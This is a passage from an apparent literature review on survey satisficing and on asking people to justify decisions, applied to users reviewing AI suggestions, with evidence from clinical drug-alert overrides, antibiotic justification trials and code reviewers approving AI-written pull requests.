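Most survey payments reward people for finishing, so a careless respondent earns as much as a careful one. Researchers have also tried paying for accuracy. In two national surveys about economic conditions, both payment for accuracy and on-screen appeals made the answers of rival parties' supporters more alike. Some people apparently knew, or could have worked out, an answer less flattering to their party. In research on inflation forecasts, people paid for accuracy rounded their answers less and relied less on rules of thumb, which suggests they put in more effort.

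Paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer, and a designer who knew which AI suggestions were wrong wouldn't need to show them. An employer could plant a few flawed suggestions and pay a bonus for each one that users caught, but users might then reject good suggestions to try to earn it. The bonus would need a matching penalty for rejecting good suggestions.

### Trap questions

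Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced this kind of trap question in 2009 under the name "instructional manipulation check". It detects people who don't read instructions, so that researchers can analyse their answers separately or leave them out.

Li (2022), working with R. Michael Alvarez, tested whether failing attention checks predicts inaccurate answers elsewhere. They compared answers to a survey conducted after the November 2018 American election with official voting records. For every type of attention check, people who failed gave less accurate answers than people who passed.

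Deleting everyone who fails an attention check can make the results worse. Suppose 700 of 1,000 respondents pass, and 70% of them voted. Of the 300 who fail, 50% voted but 60% claim they did. The true turnout is 64%. Keeping everyone gives an estimate of 67%, while deleting those who failed raises it to 70%, because the careless respondents were less likely to vote. Li found that the best approach depends partly on how closely attention is related to what the researcher wants to measure. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023) recommends using other evidence, such as response times for individual questions, and considering how the checks affect participants' trust.

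Trap questions can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In a 2015 article, "It's a Trap!", Hauser and Schwarz reported that people reasoned more systematically about tricky problems after answering a trap question. This effect is useful if the goal is careful answers, but an experiment on AI advice that starts with a trap question may make participants more careful than usual, and so underestimate how often ordinary users accept bad advice.

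### Asking people to justify their answers

Another way to increase motivation, according to Krosnick and Presser, is "occasionally asking respondents to justify their answers", so that they feel accountable for them. People who expect to explain an answer have a reason to work it out first.

Few experiments have tested this advice directly, and the closest ones had other aims. *Reducing the Threat of Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys?* describes an experiment with 4,363 respondents and ten closed questions. One group only answered the questions, while the other also had to respond to "Can you explain this answer?" on a new page after each one. This closely resembles a required reasoning prompt, but the researchers wanted to make sensitive questions less threatening, and they asked for an explanation every time.

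Hadler (2025), in *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys*, used a randomised experiment to study whether open-ended follow-up questions, called probes, change the answers to closed questions. Survey researchers often use probes to find out how people understood a question, and they worry that the probes will change how people answer. Krosnick and Presser would welcome a probe that made people think harder, but a researcher testing a questionnaire would not, because the answers might no longer show how people normally respond.

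The trials of messages give the advice some indirect support. Conrad and colleagues expected their message to work by making people feel watched, and in a 2015 experiment Clifford and Jerit warned people outright that someone would check. But neither team asked people for reasons. Outside surveys, researchers have tested asking doctors to give reasons for prescribing antibiotics.

### Whether "occasionally" is enough

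Krosnick and Presser recommend asking people for their reasons as a remedy for low effort, but people can answer "why?" with as little effort as any other question. When Sischka and colleagues made written answers compulsory, the answers got shorter and more of them were meaningless. Conrad et al., in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, found that interviewers can encourage people simply to say yes by using directive probes, which ask about a particular interpretation of a question. The effects were greater among younger and less educated people.

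Both views can be right because one concerns the decision and the other concerns the written reason. A student who expects to give a reason may examine the AI's suggestion more carefully, make a better decision and still type "it's reasonable". In terms of Krosnick's formula, the request increases the student's motivation to decide carefully but also adds a second, harder question.

The student probably feels less accountable once they learn that nobody objects to "it's reasonable". They still have to type an answer, which may tire them enough to make their decisions worse.

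Asking only occasionally should reduce this problem. For example, the tool could let the student decide on all eight suggestions, then pick one at random and ask for a reason. The student would type one reason instead of eight. A student who skimmed four of the suggestions would have a 50% chance of having to explain one of those four, and so would still have some incentive to read them all.

Two lines of research suggest that occasional requests might be enough. Conrad and colleagues found that one message slowed people down about as much as repeated messages. *The Lingering Effects of Survey Design Choices* argues that when people are asked to weigh their options carefully, they assume the request applies to later questions too, much as they would in a conversation. But a reminder differs from a demand for reasons, which people can satisfy by typing two words.

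Asking for a reason only 50% of the time doesn't deter a student from typing "it's reasonable" if their teacher or employer accepts that answer. The student needs to expect that someone will read the reason and respond to a poor one. It is at least more practical for a teacher to read one reason in eight than to read them all.

The timing of the prompt is also a problem. If the student knows in advance which suggestion they will have to explain, they can concentrate on that one and skim the rest. If the tool asks only after the decision, the student may defend the decision instead of reconsidering it. Letting the student change it while writing the reason would help with the suggestion they have to explain, but not with the others.

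An experiment could test the advice by planting flawed suggestions and randomly assigning students to give reasons for none of the suggestions, one in eight, or all of them. The most informative comparison would be between the first two groups, using only suggestions that neither had to explain. If the one-in-eight group caught more of the flaws, expecting to be asked would have improved their decisions.

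## Reviews of the theory and what it predicts for AI tools

Experiments on satisficing often disagree, so it helps to count how many results across many studies support the theory. Roberts and colleagues did this for articles published between 1987, when Krosnick and Alwin introduced the theory, and 2015. They searched academic databases for work that mentioned satisficing in surveys or cited the theory's founding papers, and found 1,526 separate records. Of these, 951 were English-language journal articles. They excluded 544 that weren't mainly about survey methods, 55 with no new data, 207 that mentioned satisficing only in passing and four others, which left 141.

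They then recorded which kinds of answer each article measured and whether these became more common under the theory's conditions for satisficing. The table gives the results for six kinds. An article that reported effects in both directions counts in both middle columns, so the last column gives the minimum number of articles with no significant effect.

| Kind of answer | Articles | Effects for the theory | Effects against it | Neither (at least) |
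| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 | 5 |
| "Don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Straightlining | 37 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Unanswered questions | 34 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Middle answers | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |

If the theory had no predictive value, significant effects should support and contradict it about equally often. Chance alone would then produce 22 or more supporting effects out of 28 only about twice in a thousand tries, so the result for response order is unlikely to be luck. It would produce eight or more out of 14 about 40% of the time, so the result for acquiescence could easily be luck. This is only a rough check, partly because the review covered only journal articles, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

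Acquiescence and straightlining therefore have a poor record, and they are the two shortcuts that most resemble accepting every AI suggestion and typing the same reason each time. Roberts and colleagues suggest that culture and personality also affect acquiescence, and that researchers measure these behaviours in too many different ways. Reuning and Plutzer's simulation showed that straightlined answers can also be true.

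Of the causes of satisficing, task difficulty most often had a significant effect, in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, compared with 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. These counts apparently include effects in either direction. The figure for motivation is also less certain, because two coders reading the same article agreed only 67% of the time on whether it examined motivation. The lead author settled the disagreements.

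The theory's formula implies that the causes interact. Of the 64 articles that could have tested this, 32 reported a significant interaction. Others may have tested for one, found none and not reported it.

### When a null result counts

Roberts and colleagues complain that researchers rarely count null results against the theory. Those who find no effect usually conclude that people weren't satisficing in that survey, rather than that the theory is wrong or incomplete.

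Suppose a bus company offers half its passengers a prize for careful survey answers, and 8% of passengers straightline with or without the prize. The company could conclude that motivation doesn't affect straightlining, that the prize was too small, or that everyone was already trying hard. Under either of the last two explanations, the result doesn't count against the theory, yet the company would have counted a drop in straightlining as support for it.

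Researchers usually infer effort from the answers, so they can take unchanged straightlining as a sign that effort didn't change either. The company could instead ask passengers how hard they tried. If passengers offered the prize reported trying much harder but still straightlined as often, that would count against the theory.

About two in five of the 141 articles weren't explicitly guided by the theory, and some of those weren't meant to test it. Many compared telephone with web surveys, for example, and mentioned satisficing as a possible reason for the differences. Roberts and colleagues found little work testing whether satisficing or another theory predicted better.

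### Two rival theories

Piesch and Keusch (2025), in *Assessing response quality in surveys*, point out that survey researchers mostly treat acquiescence and straightlining as satisficing, while psychologists often treat them as response styles. The two ideas assume different mental processes, but researchers use the terms interchangeably. Piesch and Keusch's review, which they presented at a conference in July 2025, covers studies since 2010 and examines whether the various signs of poor answering have a common cause. If they don't, a designer can infer little about typed reasons from even good evidence about option order. The uneven results in the table above suggest caution in making that inference.

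A response style is a person's lasting habit of answering a certain way regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree, some tend to disagree, and others prefer the ends or the middle of a scale. The habit of disagreeing is hard to explain as satisficing because, on Krosnick's account, a person who stops thinking early should usually agree.

Careless responding means answering without paying attention to the content. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, describes it as an extreme form of satisficing in which people may ignore the survey's content altogether. The framework in *Characterizing response quality in surveys with multi-item scales* separates "insufficient effort responding" from response styles. Carelessness overlaps with strong satisficing, but Krosnick's strong satisficers still want an answer that looks reasonable. A user who types "it's reasonable" therefore fits strong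 satisficing better than one who types "asdf" and makes no attempt to look reasonable.

*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) criticises much earlier work for blaming poor answers on low motivation while neglecting people's cognitive ability. The two causes suggest different remedies. Simplifying the prompt won't help much if users don't care, and asking them to be careful won't help much if they care but can't judge the suggestion.

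The table shows what each theory should predict for a required reasoning prompt. The predictions are inferences, since nobody developed these theories with AI tools in mind.

| Situation | Satisficing | Response style | Careless responding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions become harder to judge | Reasons get thinner | Little change | Little change, since the user isn't reading |
| The user reaches the end of a long session | Reasons get thinner | Little change | Reasons were poor from the start |
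| The user moves to an easier task they care about | Reasons improve | The same habit continues | Reasons improve only if the user starts reading |
| A suggestion is plainly absurd | Weak satisficers usually notice | People who tend to agree accept it more often than others | Users accept it as often as any other |

### Lasting habits and changing circumstances

People's answering habits seem to last. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart. They measured the tendencies to agree, to disagree, and to choose middle or extreme answers, and found that these tendencies had an important stable component. The questionnaires had no items in common, so people couldn't have produced this result by repeating their earlier answers.

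Bais, Schouten and Toepoel reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (Statistics Canada, 2022). They examined eight behaviours, including straightlining, acquiescence and primacy, in ten surveys of the same Dutch panel. If low ability causes satisficing, some age or education groups should have taken more shortcuts consistently across the surveys. No group did so for any of the eight behaviours. Groups often showed more of a behaviour than other people in one survey and less in another.

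Some results fit the theory. Young and less educated people gave more "don't know" answers in several surveys. But highly educated people chose options near the top of the list more often, the reverse of what Krosnick and Alwin found among Americans in 1984.

The rate of straightlining seemed to depend more on the survey than on the age group. Among people aged 65 to 74, it ranged from 2% in one survey to 36% in another. Within a single survey, the difference between this group and people aged 75 and over was never more than 11 percentage points. Some of the variation between surveys must come from questions to which a respondent can truthfully give identical answers.

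The two studies are compatible because Bais and colleagues compared groups and Weijters and colleagues followed individuals. Demographics explained only a small part of the stable habits that Weijters and colleagues found, so a person can keep the same habit for a year without everyone of the same age or education sharing it. An earlier paper by Bais and colleagues, *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (2020), looked at individuals and found signs of consistency mainly in how fast they answered and how often they refused to. *Identifying Optimizers, Extremists, and Indifferents* reports broader consistency, with the same three types of respondent appearing in all three rounds of a panel.

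Both the person and the situation evidently affect how people answer, and neither satisficing nor response styles can explain everything. An AI tool's records could help separate the two influences. If a user writes specific reasons in the morning and "fine" in the afternoon, the change is probably due to circumstances. Writing "fine" from the first day, in every tool and for every kind of suggestion, looks more like a habit.

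### Survey researchers who study AI advice

Most research on AI advice doesn't draw on survey satisficing. Tao and colleagues, for example, attribute uncritical acceptance of this advice to people's deference to automated systems and preference for quick judgments. Li applies the theory to AI, but treats the AI model as the respondent. When Li reordered the answer options or reversed the question, 5% to 25% of the models' classifications of scientific papers changed.

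*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compares survey respondents with users of AI advice more directly. Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, who co-wrote it, also worked on the filter-question experiments, in which people learn to say "no" to avoid follow-ups. The paper starts from dependent verification, in which one person checks how another has coded a survey answer. Research on this practice suggests that checkers minimise mental effort, use rules of thumb, let their trust in the source affect their judgment, and expect the suggested codes to follow some logic. All four tendencies make checkers likely to accept a code they should have changed.

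Beck and colleagues also expect people who check AI output to avoid a choice that requires a justification or an answer to a follow-up question when the other choice does not. They cite the filter-question experiments as evidence, so for this prediction the researchers themselves connect surveys to AI tools.

They tested a version of it with 2,784 online workers, who checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. To reject a figure, half the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group missed more errors, as predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared after controlling for workers' characteristics. Entering a number differs from giving a reason, however, because a worker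 has to find the right number but can make up a reason.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already doing their best, that the task was too hard, or that the bonus (£0.75) was too small or seemed out of reach. Any of these could be true, but Roberts and colleagues object to explanations of this kind, which account for the result without giving up the idea that more motivation produces more careful work.

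### Four predictions

Survey research suggests four things users will do when a tool requires reasons. Beck and colleagues predicted the drift in AI tools, but the rest is inferred from survey findings. The ratings below are judgments about the survey evidence only.

| Prediction | Closest survey behaviour | Survey support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users drift towards the choice that needs no reason | False "no" answers to filter questions | Strong |
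| Reasons get thinner as prompts accumulate | Shorter written answers late in a questionnaire | Fairly strong within a session, weak across months |
| Users give stock reasons | Short or meaningless answers to compulsory questions | Moderate |
| Users repeat the same text | Straightlining | Weak |

**Drift.** This prediction has the best support because the filter-question experiments randomised the format and official records backed up the result. If users of an AI tool would otherwise reject 30% of its suggestions, a drift of five percentage points, similar to the gaps that Bach and colleagues reported, would lower that to 25%. The drift could be larger than in surveys, because people usually know whether they bought a bus ticket but may have no firm view about an AI's suggestion. If a tool asks for reasons only when users accept a suggestion, they should instead reject suggestions more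 often.

This prediction is about the user's decision, while the other three are mainly about the text. Whether the drift toward accepting suggestions does harm depends on which rejections disappear. Users who would have rejected a good suggestion for no particular reason are better off accepting it to save typing.

The experiments on questionnaire length suggest that, within a session, users' written reasons will get worse before their decisions do. A designer who saw only the reasons might wrongly conclude that users had stopped thinking about their decisions.

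The evidence on longer periods is inconsistent. Straightlining increased in Schonlau and Toepoel's panel, but Kraemer and colleagues found no steady change in other shortcuts. In one of their questions, moving an option to the top of the list raised its share by 28 percentage points in the first round and by 14 to 21 points in later rounds. If anything, choosing an option because it came first became less common, though only one later round differed significantly from the first.

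The theory predicts that strong satisficers will often give stock reasons, which are short phrases that fit any suggestion. Tao and colleagues found many of these, such as "worth adding". Sischka et al.'s experiment on compulsory written answers also supports the prediction, but survey researchers have paid more attention to tick-box answers than to written ones. Only 8 of the 141 articles that Roberts and colleagues reviewed used the length of written answers as a sign of quality. Task difficulty has a good record of predicting satisficing, so stock reasons should be most common for suggestions that are hard to judge.

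Typing the same reason for several suggestions resembles straightlining, which is choosing the same answer for every item in a survey grid. Straightlining has a poor record as a sign of satisficing, so repeated reasons are a poor sign too. A repeated reason can be accurate. For example, a student might reject three suggestions because each would make the proposal too long. Repeating a phrase also takes more effort than ticking the same column again, unless the user can paste it, so some users may type a single letter instead.

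Some students in Tao and colleagues' study rejected every flawed suggestion and gave "Not really necessary" as their reason. The text looks perfunctory, but the decisions were right. The students might have judged the suggestions carefully and not bothered to explain, or they might have been turning down extra work out of habit. To find out which, a researcher would have to check whether the same students also rejected the good suggestions.

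### How AI tools differ from surveys

Unlike survey respondents, users of an AI tool may have to live with the result. This should make them try harder at the decision, but not at explaining it, because the explanation doesn't improve the result once they have made up their minds.

*OmniScribble* (2026) describes users who seem to have weighed effort against results in this way. Eight people used an AI tool that proposed ways to animate their sketches. They accepted most proposals immediately, often because an imperfect result was good enough and a better one wasn't worth the wait. But five stepped in at least once, when a correction seemed worth the effort. This is closer to Herbert Simon's original idea of satisficing than to survey satisficing, where respondents lower the standard for an answer that somebody else needs. The sample was very small, and participants didn't have to type reasons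 for their choices.

An AI tool also gives users an answer and words to justify it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI often kept text that merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say, partly because judging a suggestion was easier than writing something themselves. Agree/disagree survey questions also offer a claim to accept, but seldom an argument for it. A student told that moving the hypothesis will "improve the flow" can type "improves the flow", which is relevant, fairly specific and requires no thought. The usual signs of effort in written answers are therefore less useful here. A reason that mentions something in the draft that the AI didn't would be better evidence that the student had looked at it.

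Prompts in a work tool may also recur for months. Panel surveys are the nearest comparison, but Kraemer and colleagues' later questionnaires took about 15 minutes each and came once a month or less. A doctor who has to justify ten decisions a day will write about 200 reasons in a month, so a habit has far more opportunity to form. Panel members can also quit, and between 36% and 47% of Kraemer and colleagues' participants dropped out before the last round. Their main analysis covered only people who completed all six rounds. A doctor who is fed up with the prompts usually has to keep answering them, so the average quality of answers could decline at work even if it holds steady in a panel.

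A tool could refuse perfunctory reasons, which an ordinary web survey rarely does. Leybzon and colleagues note that if their AI telephone interviewer is too strict about acceptable answers, people may become frustrated and hang up, while a lenient one accepts poor answers. Users of a work tool can't quit the way a survey respondent can, but they can have a chatbot write the reason.

Users also differ in how much they trust AI, and trust isn't among Krosnick's three causes of satisficing. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more of its errors. They may have tried as hard as the sceptics but expected fewer errors.

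Finally, low effort can be sensible when a tool is reliable. Suppose checking a suggestion takes two minutes and catches four out of five bad ones. Checking 100 suggestions then takes 200 minutes. If half of them are bad, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment, the user catches 40 errors, or one every five minutes. If only five are bad, the user catches four, or one every 50 minutes. That much time may be worth spending to catch a wrong prescription, but hardly to catch a misplaced comma.

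Relying less on the AI can also make decisions worse. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were right 85% of the time. Making them more concerned about how they looked to others led them to follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. According to Krosnick's theory, having someone read users' reasons should reduce satisficing, but it could also lead users to reject correct recommendations if they think that agreeing with the AI makes them look lazy.

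## Records from working systems that ask people to review or give reasons

Hospitals were asking doctors for reasons long before AI tools included such prompts. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software compares it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies and warns of possible harm. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, and many systems prompt for a reason when the doctor overrides it. Their records cover millions of decisions made during ordinary work rather than in experiments.

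Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, such as a list of interacting drugs, not AI. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so doctors can learn which warnings to ignore, but an AI's mistakes are harder to predict. A doctor who overrides a warning is also defending an order they had already decided on, whereas the student with eight suggestions is responding to someone else's idea.

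### What doctors enter when they override a warning

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six American medical centers for veterans. For critical warnings, which made up 72% of the total, the software required a typed reason. Yet 53% of these reasons were blank, possibly because the software accepted the space bar or enter key as an answer.

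The reasons went to pharmacists, who had to decide whether the prescription was safe to fill. Two pharmacists on the research team rated a reason as useful if it showed that the doctor knew about the danger and had done something to reduce it. Only 20% of the critical overrides came with a useful reason, or 43% of those with some text. "Patient has been taking combination" was a common entry, but it counted as useful only if the doctor added that the patient had had no problems.

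The software may have produced some of the poor entries. When an order set off several warnings, the software asked for one comment and attached it to all of them. A researcher looking for repeated text could easily mistake these copies for a doctor's habit of entering the same comment.

The study suggested replacing the text box with a menu of reasons, which many other hospitals use. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examines one such system at two Saudi hospitals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers a large referral hospital, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers allergy warnings from 2023.

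| Records | Overrides | Most common menu choice | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi hospitals | 4,231,743 | "Physician approved override" | 43% |
| Referral hospital | 6,551 | Will monitor, as recommended | 33% |
| Primary care | 496 | "Will monitor as recommended" | 44% |
| Allergy warnings | 100,418 | "Interaction noted, will take precautions" | 43% |

The Saudi menu shows that a required choice can yield little information. "Physician approved override" is true of nearly every override, so it explains nothing. Doctors chose another option, "no overridden reason selected", 38% of the time. Together these two choices account for about four in five overrides. A prompt for typed text followed the menu. Doctors used it in about one override in 300, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

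The other menus had more meaningful options, but doctors most often chose promises such as "will monitor". Nobody can check a promise when the doctor clicks it, whereas a pharmacist could check a claim that the patient has tolerated two drugs together before. A promise is also easy to defend, which is what Krosnick's strong satisficers look for in an answer. Still, many doctors who click "will monitor" do intend to monitor the patient. Some options may also be popular partly because of their place on the menu, as the survey experiments on option order would suggest.

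Menus seem to reduce blank answers. At the referral hospital, which used a menu, doctors gave no reason for 13% of overrides, compared with 53% for the text boxes in the veterans' system. But the hospitals differed in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to a menu or a text box. Menus also lose information that doctors sometimes want to give. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors typed 98 comments about the blood pressure warning. Some explained that another doctor was responsible for the problem or that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others complained that the warning disrupted their work, all of which can help a designer fix the warning.

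### Empty reasons and sound decisions

Most of the Saudi doctors' decisions to override warnings seem to have been better than the reasons they gave. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Many of the warnings weren't worth acting on. The software produced more than three warnings for every drug ordered for an inpatient, and 80% of all its warnings concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor could set off several of these by combining tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner.

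But the pharmacists approved of only 16 of the 37 overrides they checked for newly recorded allergies. Doctors who have learned to dismiss pointless warnings can also dismiss dangerous ones, and both take the same two clicks. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged about a third of the 496 overrides inappropriate, including overrides for drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

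These figures don't show whether doctors who gave better reasons also made better decisions. To find out, a hospital could ask pharmacists to judge the soundness of two samples of overrides, one with specific reasons and one with reasons like "CCCC", without seeing the reasons. If the two samples were equally sound, the reasons would not indicate careful prescribing, though a pharmacist might still need them.

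Doctors overrode 92% to 99% of warnings in the three sets of hospital records that give a rate, even though these systems asked for a reason only when a doctor overrode a warning. The records therefore also qualify the prediction that people drift towards the choice that needs no reason. Obeying a warning can mean finding another drug, while overriding it takes a click or a press of the space bar. People can be expected to avoid giving a reason only when giving one takes more effort than the alternative.

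### Reasons that colleagues can read

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested a text box with a larger audience. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. It concerned illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as flu and acute bronchitis. The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive one or more of three measures, or none:

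- **Justification.** Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record said that they had given no justification.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

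In practices without a justification box, peer comparison, or suggested alternatives, the share of visits that led to an antibiotic prescription fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. In practices with the justification box, it fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, a drop about seven points larger. Peer comparison also reduced prescribing, but suggested alternatives had no significant effect.

Without a control group, the box would have appeared to cause the whole 18-point fall. The trial's pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, recorded an even steeper fall, from 24.7% to 5.2%, but found no significant link between it and any of the three measures. All the clinicians in the pilot had completed a course on prescribing beforehand, which may have been enough to change their behavior.

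The researchers followed the clinicians for a year after the main trial ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing. The follow-up's estimates for the end of the trial differ slightly from the original ones.

| Practices | When the trial ended | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
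| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification and control practices shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Only the peer comparison practices still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

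### Thought, exposure or avoiding the box

The box might have reduced prescribing by making clinicians think, by exposing their reasons to colleagues, or by giving them a small chore they could avoid by not prescribing.

Most of the drop in antibiotic prescribing faded after the box asking for reasons disappeared, so having to give reasons probably had little lasting effect on clinicians' views about antibiotics. They may still have reconsidered individual prescriptions when the box appeared, and stopped doing so once it was gone.

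*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 typed reasons from three pilot studies in Chicago in 2019, which used similar boxes for opioids, risky prescriptions for older people and unnecessary tests. Colleagues could see the reasons, and an empty box again produced a note saying that the clinician had given no justification. Clinicians typed something in 64% of cases and let the note appear in the rest, so embarrassment can't have been a strong deterrent for everyone. They explained opioid prescriptions (76% of warnings) much more often than unnecessary tests (21%), perhaps because they expected more scrutiny of opioids.

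The reasons averaged 29 characters. Some were as brief and uninformative as "discussed" or "anxiety", but "has tried 4 other therapies" is about average length and gives a colleague useful information. Three physicians rated the appropriateness of the reasons and found it uncertain for 65% of them. They had only the text to judge by, so they would often have put a good decision with a short explanation in this category.

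Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, tested a justification box for opioid prescriptions at 48 practices. Committees at the health systems had asked them not to state in the record that a clinician had given no reason, so the trial left out this embarrassing note. Clinicians prescribed opioids to 3.6% of eligible patients with the box alone and to 4.2% in the control group, but the box had no significant effect after adjusting for differences between practices.

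The opioid result is too imprecise to show that the box works because of the note. The adjusted estimate was a 26% reduction in the odds of a prescription, with uncertainty ranging from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The control group also saw a warning with prescribing advice, and opioid prescriptions were already rare, which left less room for improvement.

In the opioid trial, clinicians in all four groups went ahead with 88% of their opioid orders after seeing the advice. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had already made up their minds. If so, a box that appears after the order would mainly affect clinicians who remember it and decide not to order. Expecting the box could make them think about the decision, or it could simply deter them from ordering.

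Avoidance fits the antibiotic results well, because a chore stops discouraging people once it's gone. But clinicians can avoid the box either by prescribing fewer antibiotics, as the researchers hope, or by recording a diagnosis that doesn't trigger it, much as survey respondents falsely answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues raise this second possibility for opioids but could not test it.

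An experiment could compare the effects on prescribing of writing a reason that colleagues can see, writing a reason that nobody will see, and doing a chore of the same length, such as copying out a fixed sentence. If the chore reduced prescribing as much as the visible reason did, effort would explain the result. If only the visible reason worked, the explanation would be that colleagues could see it.

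The designers of the antibiotic prompt knew that prescribing was usually the wrong choice for these illnesses, so they could ask for an explanation only when a clinician prescribed. Anything that discouraged prescribing was likely to help, and what the clinician wrote hardly mattered to the patient. The designer of an AI tool usually doesn't know which suggestions are wrong. A prompt that only discourages users from accepting suggestions will make them reject good ones too, so it needs to get them to think about whether each suggestion is right.

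A planned trial, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, will use a machine-learning model to identify patients at elevated risk of an overdose. Clinicians who make certain risky opioid orders for those patients will see a request for justification. This is closer to the use of reasoning prompts in AI tools, but clinicians will still be explaining their own orders rather than why they accepted an AI's advice.

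### Approving code written by AI

Programmers who review AI-written code have to accept or reject it. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, an AI agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A human reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The table compares the first tenth of their reviews with the last tenth.

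| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 points and comments fell by 22%. More reviewers became more approving (52%) than less approving (28%), so a few enthusiasts don't explain the rise. The proposed changes didn't get shorter, so their length doesn't explain it either.

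Greater leniency toward all code doesn't explain the rise in approvals of AI code. Yu and colleagues checked this by collecting reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human requests and 30.7% of the AI ones. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for AI code was about 10 points higher. However, this comparison is between monthly averages, and too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds for the researchers to follow individuals.

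Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations:

- **Trust calibration.** Reviewers saw that the AI's code was usually good and reasonably became readier to approve it.
- **Workload.** A growing backlog made reviews slower, and reviewers eventually resolved more of them by approving.
- **Habituation.** After many good experiences, reviewers approved by reflex and inspected the code less.

The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, possibly caused by a growing workload. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the AI more, they would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before.

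The number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, however. Comments were optional, and reviewers often write them to point out problems, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments from equally careful reviewers. Comments could also fall just because approvals rose. Suppose reviewers leave an average of 0.4 comments when they approve and 1.2 when they don't, and read just as carefully throughout. If approval rises from 28% to 42%, the overall average falls from 0.98 to 0.86, a drop of about 11%, which is half the observed drop.

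Time is no better a measure of attention here. The median wait between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was probably time in a queue. Eye tracking measures attention more directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

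The study's biggest gap is that it didn't measure code quality. All four of the main AI agents received updates in 2025, so their work may have improved. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is some evidence against this explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had 17 or fewer reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions and so received better code.

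Satisficing theory would predict the same pattern as habituation, because approving takes one click while a useful request for changes has to explain what is wrong. To find out whether reviewers let more bad code through, researchers would need to plant known bugs or trace which approved changes later caused problems.

Yu and colleagues suggest that teams look for long runs of approvals by one reviewer and have someone else check those approvals. As with straightlining in surveys, a run of approvals can be correct, but the only loss from rechecking good code is the time it takes.

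### Repeated permission requests

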